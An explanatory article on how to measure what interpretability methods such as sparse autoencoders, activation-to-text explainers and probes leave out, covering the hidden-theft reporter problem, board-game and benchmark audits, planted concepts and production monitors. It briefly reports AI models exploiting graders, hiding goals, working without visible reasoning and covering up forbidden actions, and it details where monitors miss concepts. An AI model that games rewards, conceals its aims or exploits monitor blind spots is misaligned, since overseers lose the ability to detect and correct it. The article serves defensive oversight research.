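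To find out what information the AI has, its developers train a reporter, a model that takes the AI's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The developers can provide correct answers only for cases that people can judge. A reporter that translates the AI's representation of the diamond into words would do as well on those cases as one that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

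| Situation | AI represents | Translator's answer | Human-imitating answer | Can people provide the correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Diamond present | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Visible theft | Diamond gone | No | No | Yes |
| Theft hidden by a picture | Diamond gone | No | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last row, and no training example comes from that row. If training produces the second reporter, it would err exactly where people are deceived. This omission would be systematic, and it wouldn't depend on how rare theft is or how wide a dictionary is.

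Training might favour the wrong reporter, one that imitates a human observer instead of translating what the AI knows. The AI may represent the vault through concepts that nobody has names for, rather than in terms of diamonds and thieves. A translator would then have to learn a complicated mapping from those concepts to human ones. Imitation could be simpler, because the reporter would only need to reconstruct the video and judge it as a person would. This worry weakens as the AI's concepts get closer to ours. Language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may resemble ours somewhat, but reinforcement learning could reduce that resemblance.

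Dictionary labels and activation oracle training both allow the human-imitating solution, because in both cases the expected answer is what a well-informed reader of the text would say.

Safety-relevant computation has less room to escape an NLA's vocabulary, because a description that omits the theft will lose some reward if the activation represents it strongly enough. The results on reward-model bias also show that an NLA can report information that a reader could not get from the text, since "What is your hidden goal?" does not mention an Oxford study. But the model had read documents that already named that concept. A closer match to the vault problem would be a model that learned to exploit its graders through rewards alone, without any text describing the strategy. An NLA for that model would have to find its own words for the concept, and the reconstruction score would not show whether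 a human reader would understand them correctly.

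## How can one measure what an explanation method leaves out?

Every attempt to measure what an explanation omits needs a list of things the explainer should have reported, and that list has to come from somewhere other than the explainer. The vault problem shows why this is difficult. Nobody can score the reporter on a hidden theft, because the people who would write down the correct answer don't know about it. Researchers have taken such lists from games, artificial data, well-understood tasks and concepts they planted themselves, but the most complete lists come from the settings least like a real language model.

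### Board games

A chess transcript lists only the moves, but the moves determine where every piece stands. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) uses this fact to test dictionaries on two small language models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and probes can read the position from its activations, so it evidently represents the board. The paper lists 768 properties of the chess board, one for each type of piece on each square.

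They trained over 500 SAEs per game and scored them in two ways. Coverage treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector:

coverage = average, over all properties, of the best F1 score that any single latent achieves

Board reconstruction lets latents work together. For each property, it finds the latents that are at least 95% precise on one set of games, then predicts the property on other games whenever any of those latents is active. These were the best scores:

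| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Much of the difference between coverage and reconstruction comes from the naming limit. Many chess latents respond to a combination, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Suppose four latents each detect a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3 and are never active otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, which gives an F1 score of only 0.4. Together they detect the knight every time, but an analyst looking for a single "knight on f3" latent would not find a good one.

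The probes help to show when a low score comes from the dictionary rather than the model. The best latent for forks (one piece attacking several at once) scored 0.38, but the probe reached only 0.68, so the model may not represent forks in a form that either method can read. On whether the player to move can give check, the probe scored 0.93 and the best latent 0.54, which suggests that the dictionary missed information the model represents. Even the 0.54 is weak evidence that the latent captured something the model learned, because an SAE on the random-weight model scored 0.52.

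Another control showed that counting pieces on their starting squares can inflate scores even more. Most pieces are still there early in a game, so anyone who knows how far the transcript has run can guess much of the board. The team tested an SAE on activations after the chess model's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.52 when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. The same change lowered the probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98. The chess scores in the table leave these pieces out.

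SAEs with 8,192 latents also had higher coverage than those with 4,096, although the two widths looked equally good on the usual measures, L0 and how well they preserved the model's predictions. But the researchers chose the properties from their own knowledge of the games, so a dictionary can omit something the chess model represents and still score 1 if no player has a name for it.

### Supervised dictionaries

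Ordinary text has no rulebook from which to compute the model's state. Makelov and colleagues therefore built a reference dictionary for one task that other researchers had already studied closely, GPT-2's completion of sentences about Mary and John. They used three attributes known to matter: the answer, the repeated name and the order of the names. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is then approximately

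h ≈ overall average + v(answer) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

If an attribute is not linearly detectable in the activations, its vector shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows. This partly protects against a reference that contains attributes the model doesn't represent.

The team judged SAEs against this reference by three criteria. First, the reconstruction should be sufficient and necessary for the task. Second, exchanging a few latents should be enough to change one attribute, regardless of how those latents are labelled. Third, the labels should match what the latents do, so that editing the latents labelled "Mary" changes how the model uses that name.

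The necessity test measures omissions most directly. It replaces each activation with the overall average plus the reconstruction error, so everything the dictionary captured about the particular sentence is gone. If the model can still do the task, the error must contain information the task needs:

necessity = 1 − |S(average + error) − S(average)| / |S(normal) − S(average)|

S is the difference between the log-probabilities the model gives the right name and the wrong one, so it measures how strongly the model prefers the right name. It is normally about 3.3. If S falls to 0 with the average alone and to 0.66 with the average plus the error, the necessity score is 0.8. The error, which is the part the dictionary left out, is then enough by itself to produce a fifth of the usual preference.

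In their 2024 preprint, Makelov and colleagues reported that SAEs gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary did. The final version, from 2025, added newer SAE designs. Some of these, when trained on the task's own sentences, edited the attributes about as well as the supervised dictionary. A poor result for one SAE design therefore doesn't show that SAEs in general perform poorly.

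This kind of reference takes a lot of work to build for each new task, and it depends on which attributes the researchers choose. A dictionary that divides the task into different attributes could fail the label test and still be useful. The control test partly allows for this because it doesn't use labels.

### Probes on raw activations

A probe on the whole activation is a reference that takes less compute. If it detects a property that a similar probe on the latents misses, the dictionary has lost the property or made it harder to find. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) makes this comparison on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. Its SAE probes use the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differs most between the two classes.

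The researchers tested SAE probes in the conditions where they expected latents to help most: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test texts unlike the training texts. SAE probes had no overall advantage in any of them. They outperformed ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the datasets. When SAE probes could use latents from every token instead of only the last one, they outperformed ordinary probes 19.6% of the time on a sample of 60 datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every token too, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from a weak baseline.

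A latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms separated English sentences with and without the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 where guessing scores 0.5. On French translations it scored 0.64, and it was not active at all on the French equivalent of the phrase. The label omits this failure, so an analyst reading it would have had no reason to expect it. Other labels were wrong. For example, a latent labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified Italian concepts with a score of 0.989.

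The latents did help the team find problems in the data. One latent, which responded to ungrammatical text, often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset, and 25% of the dataset's labels were wrong according to a majority vote of three language models. Ordinary probes could find the same errors, but the team noticed them first through the SAE.

Probes can also help separate the information limit from the naming limit. Suppose a probe for dishonesty scores 0.98 on whole activations, 0.93 on all the latents and 0.70 on the best single latent. The drop of 0.05 suggests lost information, and the further drop of 0.23 shows that no single latent's label could stand for dishonesty. These scores do not show that the model uses the property.

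### How reliable are benchmark scores?

Most comparisons between dictionaries rely on the standard tests in SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of them, leaving out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault. The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the scores of two dictionaries tested once each must differ by about 3.93s to be significantly different at the 95% level.

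| Test | What it measures | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, "disentangle" score | Whether editing latents changes one attribute of a city, say, without changing others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets | How well five latents identify a concept | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic labels | How well labels predict when latents are active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets | How well one latent identifies a concept | 0.722 | 0.035 |
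| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 latents | Whether removing latents for gender, say, stops a profession probe from relying on gender | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 50 latents | Whether removing latents damages the probe for one class and spares the others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On the last test, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

A test can also give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked for this using artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and compared them with an oracle, a dictionary given the exact directions and strengths of the 4,096 most frequent features. On SCR with 10 latents, the recommended setting, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs outscored the oracle. With 500 latents, SCR scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely a dictionary's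 directions matched the true ones. SCR and TPP scores at that setting also fell as SAEs trained for longer, and Chanin advises against using either test.

Sparse probing scores tracked true quality much better, but they cannot be used to distinguish between good dictionaries. Probes using 16 latents identified single features more than 99% of the time for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across SAEs.

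Another experiment shuffled the decoder of a real Gemma dictionary, so that each latent was active on the same texts as before but had another latent's direction. The label score stayed at 0.790, which agrees with the earlier label scores for partly random dictionaries. Both sparse probing scores barely moved, but the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

The tests' rankings broadly agreed when the dictionaries were very different (average rank correlation 0.44) but hardly agreed for four variants of one design (0.08). On several tests, the best variant was different in each of three training runs. If researchers choose between similar dictionaries after one run, their choice may therefore be no better than random.

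The audit used only one language model for most comparisons, and it could not check label scores or RAVEL against known features because artificial features have no names. None of the six tests estimates how many of a model's features a dictionary lacks, although even the oracle lacked three-quarters of them.

### Planting concepts

Researchers can also create the list themselves by teaching a model some concepts and counting how many an explainer reports. Suppose it finds all 60 concepts planted. If it misses each concept independently with probability p, the chance of a perfect result is

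(1 − p)^60

This equals 5% when p is 4.9%, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%. With three misses, the bound would be about 12%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 concepts without a miss.

The calculation assumes that the concepts are independent tests. If the 60 concepts come from six families, and the explainer always finds or misses a whole family together, there are only six tests and the bound rises to 39%. The audit of the model that exploited its graders had one central planted concept, so it provides only one test of what the explainer can name, no matter how many agents find that concept.

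A test with planted concepts also needs models without those concepts, since an explainer that always reports every concept would find all 60. Researchers also have to check that the model learned each concept, for instance from its behaviour or with a probe. Otherwise they could count it as a miss when the explainer leaves out a concept the model never learned.

Even a perfect result covers only concepts like the planted ones. The bound assumes that the 60 planted concepts are a random sample, but nobody can randomly sample concepts that nobody has thought of. Planted concepts also usually come with a description in words, as the flaws in reward models did, while a strategy learned through rewards might not. Nobody knows what share of the concepts that matter resemble the planted ones, but suppose it is 80%. If the method misses at most 5% of those and an unknown share of the other 20%,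 its overall miss rate could be as high as 24%.

Researchers could make the test harder by planting concepts through rewards alone, varying how rare they are, and choosing them only after the explainer is finished. They should then report the miss rate for each type of concept, because an average would hide a type that the explainer always misses.

### When methods disagree

Comparing two explanation methods gives a rough estimate of how many concepts both miss. Suppose one finds 40 concepts, the other finds 30, and 20 are the same. The second method found half of the first one's concepts. If the two miss concepts independently, the second also found about half of all the concepts, so the total is about 60. Together they found 50, so both missed about 10.

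Two SAEs tend to fail on the same text, so it is a poor assumption that they miss concepts independently. Their shared gaps make their reports overlap more than independent reports would, which makes the estimate of missing concepts too low. False reports rarely overlap, so they make the estimate too high. The estimate is more useful for explainers that learned in different ways, such as an SAE and an NLA, once someone has checked their reports.

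When two explanations of the same activation disagree, further tests can show where one went wrong. Suppose an NLA mentions dishonesty at "desk" and the dictionary's labels do not. An analyst could apply a probe for dishonesty to the dictionary's reconstruction and to its error. If the probe responds only to the error, this suggests that the dictionary lost the concept. If it responds to the reconstruction, this suggests that the dictionary kept the concept but the labels omit it. If it responds to neither, the NLA's claim may be unfounded, or the probe may be bad. The analyst could then test whether the model uses what the probe detects by changing the activation along the probe's direction and observing the model's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise checked their audit findings with other methods.

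### What a careful report should state

Interpretability has no agreed format for reporting omissions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's internals, and cite recent calls for claims that other researchers can reproduce and prove wrong. Shi and colleagues grade claims on a scale that runs from "this feature is present" to "this explains the computation", and require an intervention for claims near the top. For an explanation built on a dictionary, the results so far suggest stating at least the following:

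| What to state | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Layer and token | The concept may be present only elsewhere |
| Width and L0 | Both affect which concepts get latents and which latents mix or have gaps |
| The dictionary's training text | Concepts that are rare in it probably have no latent |
| Error on the inputs in question | The average error can hide a failure on unusual text |
| Agreement across dictionaries | A latent may exist at only one width or in only one training run |
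| Miss and false-alarm rates on known cases | Without them, "not found" has no definite meaning |

For the inspector's sentence, the analyst might write: "At layer 20, on the word 'desk', latents for bridges and approval are active. The dictionary has 65,536 latents and an L0 of 80, and was trained on general web text. It leaves 31% of this activation unexplained, compared with 22% on average. Three of four other dictionaries also have an active latent for approval, and none of the four has a latent for dishonesty. A probe that detects 90% of known dishonest approvals does not detect dishonesty here." The evidence against dishonesty comes from the probe, and the dictionaries add almost nothing.

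### Monitoring and investigations in practice

How much an omission matters depends on how people use the explanation. In the December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey describes two main practical uses. The first is monitoring models for misbehaviour that they don't put into words. The need for this is growing because models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at working without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The second use is investigating incidents afterwards, including cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

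Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Someone investigating a known incident can try another layer or tool if an explanation does not account for it. But when a monitor misses an incident, nobody has a reason to look, so its developers have to estimate its miss rate beforehand, using cases they planted or already knew about.

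Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems and began measuring its progress by empirical feedback. Such feedback can show that a tool fails at a task even when its reconstruction and label scores look good. But people choose the tasks, so a tool could pass all of them and still miss a kind of misbehaviour that none of them includes.
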